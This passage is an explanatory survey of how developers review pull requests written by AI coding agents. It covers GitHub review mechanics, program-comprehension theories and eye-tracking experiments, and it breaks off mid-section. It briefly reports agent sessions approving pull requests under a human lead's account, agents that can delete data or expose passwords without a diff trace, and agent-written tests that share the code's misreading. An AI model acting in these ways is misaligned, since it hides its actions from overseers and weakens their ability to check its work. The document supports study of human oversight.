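# How closely developers review code written by AI agents

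## What close review of agent-written code means

Code review is the practice of reading a proposed change to a program, usually one written by a colleague, before it joins the team's shared code. Teams review code to catch defects. They also do it to spread knowledge of the code, bring newcomers in and keep some control over what goes into the product, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026).

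For most of the history of code review, reviewers could assume that a person had written the code and could explain it. That assumption fails for code written by coding agents, which are AI systems that plan and make changes to a codebase (the files that make up a program), running tools and editing several files with limited step-by-step direction. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites two surveys by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, in which 31% of developers reported using AI agents in 2025 and 59% did so in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. Teams usually still expect a person to accept the code. It is hard to establish how closely that person looks, because "looking" covers several activities and most of them leave no record.

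### One change, from prompt to merge

For example, an online shop might promise free delivery on orders of £50 or more but charge a customer for delivery on an order of exactly £50. After the customer complains, a developer types a request, called a prompt, asking a coding agent to fix the problem so that orders of exactly £50 get free delivery.

The agent then works in a loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to that company's coding agent, describes the loop as gathering context, taking action and verifying results, over and over until the task is complete. For the prompt "fix the failing tests", the agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. In the shop, the agent finds the file that sets the delivery charge, edits one line, and adds a test (a short piece of code that checks the behaviour of other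 code) for a £50 basket. The result is a diff, a display of the lines that a change adds and removes:

```
- if total > 50:
+ if total >= 50:
      delivery_charge = 0
```

The line with the plus sign replaces the line with the minus sign, so "more than 50" becomes "50 or more". The unmarked line stays the same.

The agent saves the edit as a commit, a revision with its own identifying code and a record of who made it and when. The commit sits on a branch, which the code-hosting site GitHub defines as a parallel version of the code that leaves the main version undisturbed. The developer or the agent then opens a pull request, which submits the change for discussion and approval before anyone merges it into the shared code. A pull request is agent-authored if a coding agent wrote most of its code, whoever submitted it. Some agents handle the whole sequence. For example, a developer can assign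 a bug report to Copilot, GitHub's own agent, which then does the work, opens the pull request and, according to GitHub, requests the developer's review when it finishes. New commits also trigger continuous integration, an automatic run of the project's build and tests.

A colleague then opens the changed files, and GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* advises going through them one at a time. The colleague can comment on a particular line of the diff. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists three ways to end the review. A comment gives feedback without approving the change or requesting another, an approval signals that the change is ready to merge, and a change request flags something the author should address first. Suppose the colleague requests a change because the new test covers a basket of £50 but not one of £49.99. The agent adds the missing case, the colleague approves,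 and the developer merges the pull request. The new line is then in the main branch and reaches the shop at the next release.

These decisions are less binding than their names suggest. A request for changes blocks a merge only if the repository (the project's store of code) has a rule that makes it do so, and GitHub lets owners and administrators merge without any approving review. Teams that want stricter control protect the main branch, so that no change can be merged into it without the required approvals and passing tests.

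### The developer's check and the colleague's check

Two people may look at the agent's work in this story, at different times and with different knowledge. The developer who directed the agent can watch the session as it runs, and how much code they see during it depends partly on a setting. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before every file edit and shell command (an instruction to the operating system). Another mode lets it edit files without asking. In auto mode, the default for interactive sessions in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. A developer in auto mode may well first see the delivery fix as a finished diff, or only once the pull request is open.

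Approving an agent's actions is different from reviewing its code. Wu and colleagues separate the two because an agent can delete data by running a command, or expose a password by reading a file, without leaving any trace in the diff.

The colleague reviews the code later, with only the diff, a description and perhaps a link to the customer's complaint. But this review is independent, meaning that it is done by someone other than the person who directed the agent. The directing developer framed the task, and may check the code with the same misunderstanding that went into the prompt. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, where a repository requires approvals, the approval of the developer who asked Copilot for the work does not count, and somebody else has to approve it. Researchers who count reviews must also decide whether to treat the directing developer as a reviewer or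 as an author, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that this choice can reverse a comparison with human-written code.

All of this assumes that an account represents a person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how agent sessions at Bashi AI, a London fintech startup, submitted approvals through the account of Manji, the technical lead. Manji had made the decision behind some of these approvals and left others to the agent. GitHub recorded both kinds as ordinary approvals by Manji, and nobody kept track of which were which. An AI reviewer can now also approve under its own name. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a setting, off by default, that lets Copilot's approval count toward the number of approvals required.

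### What depth consists of

Review depth is how much of a change a reviewer reads, understands and checks before deciding on it. Agarwal and colleagues at one point used a single notion of "review rigor", but found that it combined four things: depth, efficiency (roughly, how quickly the reviewing gets done), effectiveness (how well it catches problems) and the reviewer's skill. It helps to separate these because an expert may spot at a glance a bug that a novice misses after an hour of reading.

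A thorough reviewer of the delivery fix would open the diff, read the changed lines and the new test, understand what they do and why somebody wants them, test the behaviour by taking a £50 basket through checkout, and then decide whether to accept the change. A reviewer can do any of these steps without the others.

The easiest distinction to draw is between opening a file and reading it. GitHub lets reviewers mark a file as "Viewed", which collapses it and advances a progress bar, but they can mark every file this way without reading any of the code.

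Reading code does not guarantee understanding it either. Understanding requires knowing both what the code does and why. Any programmer can tell what happens when `>` becomes `>=`, but not, from those lines alone, why the threshold is where it is or what else relies on it. A human author could explain these things. Agarwal and colleagues collect complaints from practitioners that agent-written code comes without a design rationale, since no person ever formed one, and that the reviewer has to reconstruct it. When reviewers skip that work, a team builds up what some call comprehension debt, the gap between how well people understand the code and how well they need to understand it to work on it.

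Checking behaviour can supplement reading, and some reviewers use it as a substitute. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as assessing whether an agent's output is correct for the task, including constraints that nobody wrote down. People do this by inspecting code, tracing what it does as it runs, and questioning the agent. Passing tests are weaker evidence when the same agent wrote both the tests and the code, because the same misreading of the request can affect both. Tests can also pass by chance. Manji reports that an engineer at Bashi AI found a test in an agent-built pull request that failed three of five runs on the engineer's own machine, although continuous integration had passed, which the engineer called "green by luck". Reading the diff alone would probably not have exposed this. GitHub's *Giving reviews* advises that thorough reviews "go beyond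 reading the diff top to bottom".

Even when a reviewer's judgement is sound, the recorded decision may not reflect it. The same engineer approved two other pull requests on the condition that somebody first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded both as plain approvals, and both were merged without the fix.

### Careless and right, careful and wrong

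A rubber-stamp approval is one that a reviewer gives with little or no inspection of the change. The term describes how the reviewer reached the decision, not whether it was right. A reviewer could rubber-stamp the delivery fix when it is correct, or inspect it closely and still approve it when it is faulty.

Suppose the shop delivers only within Britain. A colleague who clicks "Approve" three seconds after opening the page has rubber-stamped the fix, even though the fix is correct. Now suppose the shop also ships abroad, its terms promise free delivery on foreign orders only *above* £50, and the same line of code sets both charges. A more careful colleague reads the diff twice, works out what the new symbol does, runs the tests and tries a £50 basket with a British address. Everything works, and the diff doesn't mention foreign orders, so the colleague approves it. The shop then starts paying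 for foreign deliveries that it meant to charge for.

Another reason outcomes are a poor guide to how carefully someone reviewed code is that most changes may be fine anyway. Suppose 95 of every 100 agent-written pull requests are sound. A reviewer who approves all 100 without reading them makes the right decision 95 times. A reviewer who studies every one, catches three of the five bad ones and rejects none of the good ones makes the right decision 98 times, only three more.

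### Complacency, habituation and trust

Long before coding agents existed, psychologists were studying how people supervise machines, often with pilots in mind. Research on code review uses their vocabulary.

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that has usually worked. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) summarises a definition in which a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some proper rate, and performance suffers as a result. Some researchers object that the last condition is circular because it builds the bad outcome into the definition, so they compare the person's monitoring with an optimal rate instead.

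Habituation is a weakening response to something a person meets repeatedly. In code review, it means less scrutiny after many similar reviews. The usual definition comes from Rankin and colleagues in 2009, and *Habituation to pain*, a review of pain research, quotes it. It excludes responses that weaken because the senses or muscles are tired, so skimming code because of sore eyes does not count as habituation.

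Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the system is. People overtrust a system when they rely on it uncritically and come to think it more competent than it is, which *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes in operators of very reliable machines. A reviewer who spends an afternoon re-deriving code that was fine has trusted the system too little. Wang and colleagues describe trust in coding tools as something that users keep recalibrating through repeated checks, which suggests that a reviewer who stops checking also loses the means of knowing when to trust the tool.

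The three overlap, but a shallow review doesn't always involve misplaced trust. A reviewer who distrusts an agent may still skim its code because six other pull requests are waiting. Merritt and colleagues make the general point that workload can pull attention away from monitoring even when trust is low. They also allow that it may be rational to shift attention to other work when the system is highly reliable.

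### What researchers can observe

Researchers can't directly observe a reviewer's understanding, so they work from traces, and each kind of trace gives evidence about only some steps of a review. In the table, a seeded defect is a fault that researchers put into code on purpose to count the reviewers who find it.

| Method | What researchers observe | Steps it bears on | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
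| Eye tracking | Where the gaze rests, for how long, in what order | Opening, reading | Whether the reviewer took the lines in |
| Tool logs | Clicks, scrolling, file openings, test runs | Opening, some checking | Whether anyone read what was on the screen |
| Pull request records | Comments, approvals, change requests, times | Deciding; reading, where a comment gives evidence of it | Silent reading, and checks away from the platform |
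| Experiments with seeded defects | Which faults reviewers report | The joint result of reading, understanding and checking | Which step failed when a reviewer missed a fault |
| Comprehension quizzes | Answers to questions about the code | Understanding | Whether the reviewer would have tried as hard without a quiz |
| Surveys and interviews | What developers say they do, and their reasons | Any step | What they actually did |

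A person can look at the right spot without paying attention. Merritt and colleagues cite experiments in which moving the monitoring task to the centre of the screen did not eliminate complacency. As Manji points out, an approval in a pull request record consists of an account, a revision, a state and a time, none of which measures how closely the reviewer read the code. Review latency, the time from the opening of a pull request to a review, doesn't measure reading time either, because it includes the hours when the request sat in a queue.

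Self-reports can reveal whether developers read and understood the code, but they depend on memory and candour. Manji could find out whether the startup's two engineers had read and understood every changed line only by asking them. Public writing brings further distortions. Agarwal and colleagues drew on blog posts and Reddit threads, which they treat as argument about review rather than as verified practice.

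Different methods can give conflicting results for the same review, as they would for the colleague who let the foreign-delivery bug through. An eye tracker would show a long, steady reading of both lines. The pull request record would show one approval and no comments, just as it would if the colleague had approved the change without reading it. In an experiment with that bug as the seeded defect, the colleague would count as having missed it. The colleague would get full marks on a quiz about the changed line but very few on a quiz about how the shop prices foreign orders. In a survey, the colleague would truthfully report having read every line of the diff.

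## How programmers make sense of code they did not write

Most theories of how people understand code date from the late 1970s and the 1980s, when psychologists and computer scientists began to study programmers as they read. They called the subject program comprehension. To see what each theory says a reader does, suppose that the agent at the online shop now adds a function (a named piece of code that other code can run) for discount vouchers:

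```
 1  def apply_voucher(basket, code, today):
 2      """Take a valid voucher's discount off the basket."""
 3      total = 0
 4      for item in basket.items:
 5          total = total + item.price * item.quantity
 6      voucher = find_voucher(code)
 7      if voucher is None:
 8          log.warning("Unknown voucher: %s", code)
 9          return total
10      if voucher.expiry_date < today:
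11          log.warning("Expired voucher: %s", code)
12      discount = total * voucher.percent / 100
13      return total - discount
```

Line 2 is a note for human readers. Lines 3 to 5 add up the basket, and line 6 looks up the code that the customer typed. If the voucher doesn't exist, line 8 writes a warning to the shop's records and line 9 returns the full price, which ends the function. Lines 10 and 11 check for an expired voucher and write a similar warning, but no `return` follows, so the function still deducts the discount. A customer with an expired 10% voucher therefore pays £90 for a £100 basket.

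### Building up from the lines

*Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior* (Shneiderman and Mayer, 1979) described what researchers now call bottom-up comprehension. A reader starts from the code and uses both the rules of the programming language and general ideas, such as "keep a running total", that carry over between languages. Short-term memory holds only about seven items, so the reader recognises what a group of lines does and remembers that instead of the individual lines. Psychologists call this chunking. Lines 3 to 5 become "the basket total", lines 6 to 9 become "look up the voucher and stop if there isn't one", and eventually the whole function becomes "price a basket with a voucher".

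Shneiderman and Mayer drew this idea from earlier experiments. In one, Mao-Hsian Ho asked 79 people, from non-programmers to experienced professionals, to memorise two short programs, one in its proper order and one shuffled. The non-programmers recalled both about equally badly. The professionals did badly on the shuffled program but excelled on the proper one, and their mistakes tended to change the wording but keep the meaning. For example, they might replace a variable's name with another throughout. They seem to have remembered what the program did rather than its text. This usually helps, but a reviewer who remembers lines 10 and 11 as "turn away expired vouchers" may forget the lines themselves and so not notice what is missing from them.

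The psychologist Nancy Pennington found that even experts first organised a program by control flow, the order in which its steps run, and understood its purpose later, as Wyrich (2023) recounts in *Source Code Comprehension*. Someone reading the voucher function this way would see a loop, a test that can end the function, a test that can't, and a calculation, so they would have a good chance of noticing that line 9 leaves the function and line 11 doesn't.

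### Reading down from a guess

Ruven Brooks proposed the opposite direction in papers of 1978 and 1983. In his account, later called the top-down model, a reader forms a hypothesis about the program as soon as any information arrives, then refines it until it matches the code. Someone who knows online shops could guess from the name `apply_voucher` alone that the function lowers the price if the voucher is valid. That guess leads to smaller ones about the steps, which should include finding the voucher, rejecting unknown or expired codes, and calculating the new price.

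The reader then looks for signs of each step, which Brooks called beacons. *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995) gives the example of a loop that swaps two values, which suggests to a programmer that the code is sorting something. The name "Sort" can suggest the same thing.

The voucher function has strong beacons for a rejection. Line 10 compares the expiry date with today's date, line 11 contains the words "Expired voucher", and the lines just above have the same structure and do reject the voucher. A reader checking for a rejection can assume it is there and move on to line 12, although the code does not reject the expired voucher.

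Brooks allowed for hypotheses that fail. As von Mayrhauser and Vans summarise him, the reader may find no code that supports the guess, code that fits several guesses, or code that no guess explains. Lines 10 and 11 also fit the guess that the shop accepts expired vouchers and keeps a record of them, but the reader has to think of that possibility before it can cause doubt.

Experts make such guesses easily because they have seen so much similar code. In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, Soloway and Ehrlich suggested that experts know many "plans", which are typical pieces of code for common tasks, and the conventions for combining them. One convention is that a function's name matches what it does. Another is that programs contain no useless code, from which a reader might infer that a test for expiry must affect the price. According to von Mayrhauser and Vans, experts do significantly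 better on code that follows familiar plans. Many experts match these plans to code without analysing it in depth, which the literature calls shallow reasoning.

Beginners may be less likely to make this mistake. Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002), in *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers*, found that experienced programmers concentrated on the important areas of a simple program, while novices made little distinction between areas and did not seem to use beacons. A novice might therefore work through line 11 and see exactly what it does, but not realise that it should do more.

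### Switching between the two

Stanley Letovsky thought readers use whichever direction looks more useful at the time. He based this partly on video recordings of six professionals who thought aloud while adding a feature to a program. In his model, the reader's picture of a program has a specification (the program's goals), an implementation (what the code does) and an annotation that links each goal to the code that achieves it. For the voucher function, one goal would be "expired vouchers earn no discount". A reader who tries to link that goal to lines of code will find a test and a warning but no line that withholds the discount.

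The integrated metamodel of von Mayrhauser and Vans combines Letovsky's ideas with the earlier models and describes how readers switch between them. A reviewer might start from the function's name, notice that the two `if` blocks end differently, and begin reading line by line. Tracing an expired voucher through the code, the reviewer would get a price of £90, then return to the function's purpose and ask whether anyone wanted that result.

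Wyrich reports that Koenemann and Robertson found that programmers work mainly top-down, and read bottom-up only for the code most relevant to the task or when they have no hypothesis or theirs has failed. If that is right, a reviewer whose guesses all seem right may never start the bottom-up reading that would expose a bug.

Researchers still describe comprehension in these terms. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), for example, presents the same two directions and switching between them. But the early evidence came mostly from small programs. In 1995 von Mayrhauser and Vans found only one experiment on the elements of comprehension that used more than 40,000 lines of code, and two that used between 900 and 40,000. They also point out that most of the models assume a reader who wants to understand all the code, and reviewers often don't.

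### What the lines do and what they are for

Pennington also distinguished a reader's text model of what the lines do, which she called the program model, from a situation model of what they are for in the world outside the program. Von Mayrhauser and Vans give the example `pcboards = pcboards - sold`. In the text model, this line subtracts one number from another, and in the situation model it reduces a stock of circuit boards by the number sold.

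A reviewer can have a perfect text model of the voucher function and still not know whether it contains a bug. The shop's manager may have decided to honour expired vouchers and wanted a count of them, in which case the code is right and only the word "valid" in line 2 is wrong. Or the checkout page may turn away expired vouchers before it calls this function. A diff gives the reviewer mostly local clues, and Letovsky and Soloway (1986) warned in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension* that understanding based only on such clues can go wrong.

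A person who had written the function by hand would probably know the answer. For Brooks, programming means translating a real-world problem into code through several stages (here, from vouchers to pricing rules to arithmetic to Python), and a later reader has to reconstruct those stages from the code. The computer scientist Peter Naur went further in *Programming as Theory Building*, arguing that the main result of programming is the programmers' insight into the matter at hand, which he called a theory, rather than the program text. To judge a missing `return`, a reviewer has to rebuild enough of the insight that the author already had.

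A developer who prompts an agent to write code falls between someone who wrote the code and someone who has never seen it. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) describe the differences in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, where they designed an experiment to study them. People who wrote the code can compare it with what they remember writing and why. People who have never seen it must trace it and judge it against a description of the task. People who had an agent generate it have written prompts and judged the output, but have constructed little or none of the code themselves.

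### Understanding as the hard part of review

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird found the same problem in everyday work at Microsoft in 2012. They observed and interviewed 17 developers, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers. They had not planned to ask about understanding, but it came up more clearly in the interviews than any other difficulty. One senior developer said the hardest thing was "understanding the reason of the change", which is part of the situation model.

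In the survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed. The programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding. Yet only 14% of the comments concerned defects, most of them simple logic errors, while 29% suggested improvements such as clearer code or the removal of unused lines.

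Bacchelli and Bird conclude that reviewers find fewer and shallower defects than they hope to because they don't understand the changes well enough. The comment counts alone can't establish this, since the code may have contained few serious defects. But some developers admitted in interviews that they looked only for obvious bugs when the code was outside their own area, which makes the conclusion more convincing.

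In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) applied Letovsky's model to code review. They watched ten experienced reviewers think aloud through 25 real reviews. In 23 of these, the reviewer built context before inspecting the code, usually from the pull request's title and description. Reviewers often formed a picture of the solution they expected and compared the code with it, much as Brooks described. One reviewer said, "This is pretty much what I expected to see. So I'll just approve it."

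Reviewers did not always aim to understand a change fully. Some covered only part of it or only certain aspects, and some settled for a superficial understanding and relied on passing tests or other reviewers' expertise. Colleagues had recommended most of these people as great reviewers, so good reviewers evidently read shallowly at times too. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues stress that a team can also reach understanding together, over several rounds and with help from the code's author.

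### Predictions for agent-written code

The classic models come from research on code that people wrote. Applied to agents, they yield predictions, which experiments have to test.

Someone reviewing an agent's code can't rely on an author's memory of writing it. That could be a serious loss, because Bacchelli and Bird report that reviewers went to talk to the author in person 20% to 40% of the time. The developer who directed the agent knows what they asked for, but may not know why line 11 lacks a `return`. A saved session may contain a clue. The reviewer can also ask the agent, but an explanation produced afterwards may be just another reading of the same code. Developers who direct an agent therefore probably understand its code less well than code they wrote themselves, but better than a stranger's.

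A second difficulty is that the intent may be stated only in the prompt. A reviewer who sees the request "expired vouchers should earn no discount" can check the code against that goal. Without the request, the reviewer has to infer the goal from the code, and code will nearly always match a goal inferred from it. If Letovsky's model is right, reviewers who see the request should catch more omissions than those who see only the diff, except where the missing requirement was never written down.

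If agents tend to write conventional code, with descriptive names and standard idioms, their code will be full of beacons. Reviewers should then form an understanding of it faster than they would with eccentric code. That understanding should be just as accurate if the code does what it appears to do, but wrong if it doesn't. The defects reviewers would be most likely to miss are ones like the voucher bug, where a familiar pattern is missing one working part. This prediction is about comprehension. Whether polished code makes reviewers more willing to approve it is a separate question.

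### How researchers measure comprehension

Testing any of this requires a measure of understanding, and researchers have not settled on one. Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner (2022), in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*, examined 95 experiments published between 1979 and 2019. Some experiments used several kinds of task:

| What participants had to do | Experiments (of 95) |
|---|---|
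| Give information about the code, such as its output or a summary | 77 |
| Give an opinion, such as how easy the code was to understand | 27 |
| Debug the code, usually by finding a fault | 11 |
| Change or complete the code | 8 |

These tasks can test different things. The question "What does a customer with an expired 10% voucher pay for a £100 basket?" tests the text model, and the answer is £90. A reader can't tell from the function alone whether that customer should get a discount, so asking that tests the situation model. Wyrich notes that the few studies comparing common measures of comprehension mostly found no correlation between them.

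Checking that the code works is not a safe substitute for any of these measures. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten experienced developers use a coding agent. One developer passed most of the tests but could not explain the solution. The researchers graded explanations of the finished code separately from explanations of how the work had gone, since a developer may describe the session well without understanding the code it produced.

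The older experiments are an imperfect guide to review for other reasons too. The median experiment had 34 participants, and about half of the experiments used only students. Wyrich and colleagues included only studies that measured bottom-up comprehension, and in 15 of these the researchers forced line-by-line reading, for instance by disguising names or removing comments and beacons. That is a sensible way to isolate one process, but it removes the cues that would mislead a reader of the voucher function. Oertel and colleagues examined the same 95 experiments and found none that measured how well people understood their own code, which is the natural baseline for judging how well they understand an agent's. None of the 95 investigated the effects of better comprehension either, such as whether it makes someone a better judge of a change.

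## What eye tracking and tool logs show about reading

Researchers record eye movements or log activity in the code editor to find out what developers look at when they read code, whereas quizzes test what they understood. Most of these eye-tracking and logging studies used short pieces of code or earlier tools that suggested a few lines at a time, so they are only indirect evidence of how developers review whole changes written by coding agents.

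### What an eye tracker records

An eye tracker, often fixed below the monitor, estimates many times a second where on the screen a person is looking. Software then matches each location to a line or word of code.

When people read, their eyes rest on one point and then jump to another. The rests are called fixations and the jumps are called saccades. Studies of programmers usually count a fixation when the eye stays still for more than 200 milliseconds. Researchers also divide the screen into areas of interest, the regions they want to analyse separately. In the voucher function, lines 10 and 11, which test for an expired voucher, could form one area of interest. A tracker might show that a reviewer's eyes rested there eight times, for three seconds in total.

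Researchers treat the total fixation time in an area as the time someone spent processing the code there. They often read longer individual fixations as a sign of difficulty or concentration. Short saccades suggest close reading, and long ones suggest skimming. These are inferences, since time spent looking at a line doesn't prove the reader understood it.

Eye trackers also have some measurement error. In *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, Al Madi (2022) excluded recordings with an error of more than 1.5 degrees. At 70 cm from the screen, 1.5 degrees is nearly 2 cm, which can span several lines of code. Findings about a block of code are therefore more reliable than findings about a single line.

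### The same code with and without an AI label

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports the eye-tracking experiment closest to ordinary review of AI-written code. The participants were 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years in the industry. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, presented as pull requests that added a new file, and had up to ten minutes per file.

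People had written all of the code. The researchers adapted it from versions of two open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and falsely labeled some segments as the output of "CodeForgeAI", an invented chatbot. Psychologists call this a Wizard of Oz design because participants attribute a person's work to a machine. Each label gave a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the editor highlighted the whole segment.

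The seven segments were 2 to 25 lines long. Each one carried the label for some participants and not for others, and every participant saw two files with labels and two without. The researchers rotated the order of the files so that practice and tiredness would not favour either condition. This is a strong design because the code was identical in both conditions, so any difference between them can't be due to AI code being harder to read.

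Participants fixated longer on code with the label. On the 25-line segment, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, which implies an increase from roughly 25 seconds to 40. On a six-line segment with nested conditions, it added about 5 seconds to an average of 15. It made little difference on short and simple code.

Overall, the label increased fixation time by an estimated 39% or so, before adjustments for particular segments. The 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value, according to the statistical model) was roughly 9% to 75%. On the logarithmic scale used in the analysis, the estimate was 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.56. The label very probably had an effect, but its size is uncertain. The amounts of time are also small. Even with the label, 40 seconds on 25 lines is 1.6 seconds a line, although this excludes time spent writing comments or looking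 elsewhere.

Saccade length did not change with the label (estimated effect 0.01, interval −0.07 to 0.10). In most segments, the average eye jump was 85 to 110 pixels with or without the label. In the two shortest segments, the averages with and without the label differed by 20 to 25 pixels, about the length of a word, but in opposite directions.

In interviews afterwards, many participants said they had reviewed the AI-labelled code more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues conclude that these people had spent longer on it but had not read it more closely. Twenty of the 32 said that the label hadn't changed their approach or criteria, including one who had decided early on "that it's all code", but they also tended to give the labelled segments or their prompts some extra attention. One test manager trusted AI code more than human code and reported giving it little attention unless there was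 time to spare, but the gaze recording showed more time on the labelled segments. Developers' survey answers about how carefully they read therefore need checking against what they do.

Some of the extra time may have come from having a prompt to compare with the code, or from the highlighting, rather than from suspicion of AI. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review. Some treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth between it and the code, while others read it first, as documentation. The highlighting may also have drawn their attention. A third condition with the same highlighting and a similar task description, but a human author's name, could have separated these effects from suspicion of AI.

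### Whether short saccades mean a thorough review

Khojah and colleagues measure thoroughness by saccade length, because research into reading found that people make shorter saccades when a text is difficult or when they are trying to work out its meaning. Saccade length is therefore a reasonable way to tell reading from skimming, but a weaker way to tell a thorough review from a cursory one.

Suppose a reviewer reads the voucher function twice, first to see what it does and then to follow an expired voucher through it. The second reading doubles the fixation time and could well expose the missing `return`. But if the reviewer's eyes move in same-sized steps both times, the average saccade length stays the same, so that measure does not reflect the extra thoroughness. Another reviewer might look back and forth between "valid voucher" in line 2 and the expiry test in line 10. Those long jumps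 would count as skimming, even though comparing the two lines is a good way to find the bug.

Average saccade length may also depend heavily on code layout and type size. An earlier experiment, *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020), also compared human and machine labels. According to Khojah and colleagues, it found no significant difference in saccade length either, and an average of about 100 pixels. Reviewers may read equally closely whoever they think wrote the code, or saccade length may hardly change with how carefully they read. We can't tell which from these two experiments.

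Fixation time may be the better measure. Khojah and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Chandrika and colleagues in which the time reviewers fixated on buggy code correlated with the number of bugs they found. The correlation is still ambiguous, because someone who has noticed a bug will naturally keep looking at it.

The "same scrutiny" in the title of Khojah and colleagues' paper refers to the same saccade length. Counting the defects that participants found would have been the most direct test. The researchers put faults in the files, such as wrong variables and function calls, to make the reviews realistic, but they told participants that their performance wouldn't be assessed and did not score which faults anyone reported. So it is unknown whether the extra 15 seconds helped reviewers find faults.

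### Experiments that point in other directions

Al Madi found that students paid less attention to code when working with an AI. Computer science students wrote a Minesweeper game for 20 minutes with Copilot, which at that time suggested code as they typed, and for 20 minutes with a human partner. With the human, they spent half the time as "driver", typing, and half as "navigator", watching and commenting. The 15 students with usable gaze data looked at each word or symbol of code for an average of 585 milliseconds with Copilot, compared with 696 as driver and 664 as navigator. They also made fewer fixations on each one with Copilot.

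Al Madi interprets this as less inspection of the AI's code, and reports seeing some students accept suggestions with little or no inspection. That may be right, but the conditions also differed in other ways. A human partner talks about the code, which gives both people a reason to look at it. After adjusting for time, the students produced an average of 19 lines with Copilot, compared with 11 as driver and 15 as navigator. When people have more code on the screen in the same amount of time, they give each word less attention even if they are just as careful. The measurements also covered the code on the screen in each condition, not just the code Copilot wrote.

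Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, got a result closer to that of Khojah and colleagues. They gave 28 participants, mostly students, three Java programs containing faulty code that Copilot had actually written, and asked them to check and repair it. They told half the participants where the code came from. Eleven of the other 14 said afterwards that they hadn't realised an AI wrote it.

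In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the participants who knew spent 23% more time fixating (254 seconds per task against 207) and repaired more of the 12 bugs (58% against 45%). They also seemed to search through the code more, using features that jump to where something is defined or used, but the evidence for that is weaker (p = 0.078, above the usual 0.05 threshold). The experiment can't show that the extra looking caused the better repairs, since the informed group also used Copilot more to make them.

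In an experiment by Bertram and colleagues, automatic repair tools produced all the patches (small fixes to existing code), but the researchers labelled some as human-written and others as machine-generated, according to Tang and colleagues. Khojah and colleagues report that reviewers who saw the machine label moved their gaze from the code to the tests. Khojah and colleagues could not have observed this shift in their own study because they gave participants no tests. The shift matters for reviews of agent-written code because the agent may have written the tests as well.

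Labels that have nothing to do with AI can also change how people read code. In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed six patches to an open-source Java program. The labels varied the patch's priority (high or low) and its author (a senior developer on $100 an hour or a junior one on $40). Students fixated for 15% longer on patches labeled high priority (271 seconds against 236) and looked more at the relevant tests. On patches labeled low priority, they put more effort into the methods (functions) that had been changed.

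This extra attention did not clearly improve their decisions. They judged 70% of the high-priority patches correctly and 63% of the low-priority ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The patch author's seniority made almost no difference to total fixation time, although students looked more at the relevant methods when they believed a senior developer had written the patch. Most said that neither urgency nor seniority affected whether they accepted a patch.

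| Experiment | Task | What the researchers varied | Main difference in gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khojah and colleagues | Review human-written code | AI label on some segments | More time on labelled code, same saccade length |
| Al Madi | Write a game | Copilot or a human partner | Less time on each word or symbol with Copilot |
| Bertram and colleagues | Review machine-made patches | Human or machine label | From code towards tests with the machine label |
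| Tang and colleagues | Repair faulty Copilot code | Whether participants knew its origin | More time when they knew |
| Yabesi and colleagues | Review Java patches | Priority and author's seniority | More time on high-priority patches |

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments made different comparisons. Khojah, Tang and their colleagues compared people who looked at the same code but had different beliefs about who wrote it. In both experiments, people who thought an AI had written the code looked at it for longer. Al Madi compared working with Copilot to working with a human colleague. A programmer can be more suspicious of code when it is labelled as AI-written, and still look at the screen less when accepting Copilot's suggestions than when working with a colleague.

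The task also affects how closely people read. Tang and colleagues asked participants to repair code, so they had good reason to expect faults and keep looking until they found them. A reviewer deciding whether to approve a pull request may not expect any. Al Madi's students had a game to finish, and time spent inspecting a suggestion delayed the rest of their work.

A developer who directs a coding agent is more like Al Madi's students, and a colleague who later reviews the pull request is more like the practitioners in Khojah's experiment. If the comparison holds, the developer may look at the code less than they would when working with another person, while a clear label saying that an agent wrote the change may make the colleague look longer. No experiment described here tested this with an agent's change to several files. The effect of such a label may also fade in a team where nearly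 every pull request carries one. People in a quiet laboratory who know that a camera is tracking their eyes may well read more carefully than they would at work.

### Time spent checking AI output

Eye trackers are awkward to use outside a laboratory, so other researchers have relied on logs from programming tools. A simple log can be misleading, as an early example shows. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied 21 programmers using the August 2022 version of Copilot. Copilot suggested anything from part of a line to a whole function in grey text, which the programmer could accept by pressing a key.

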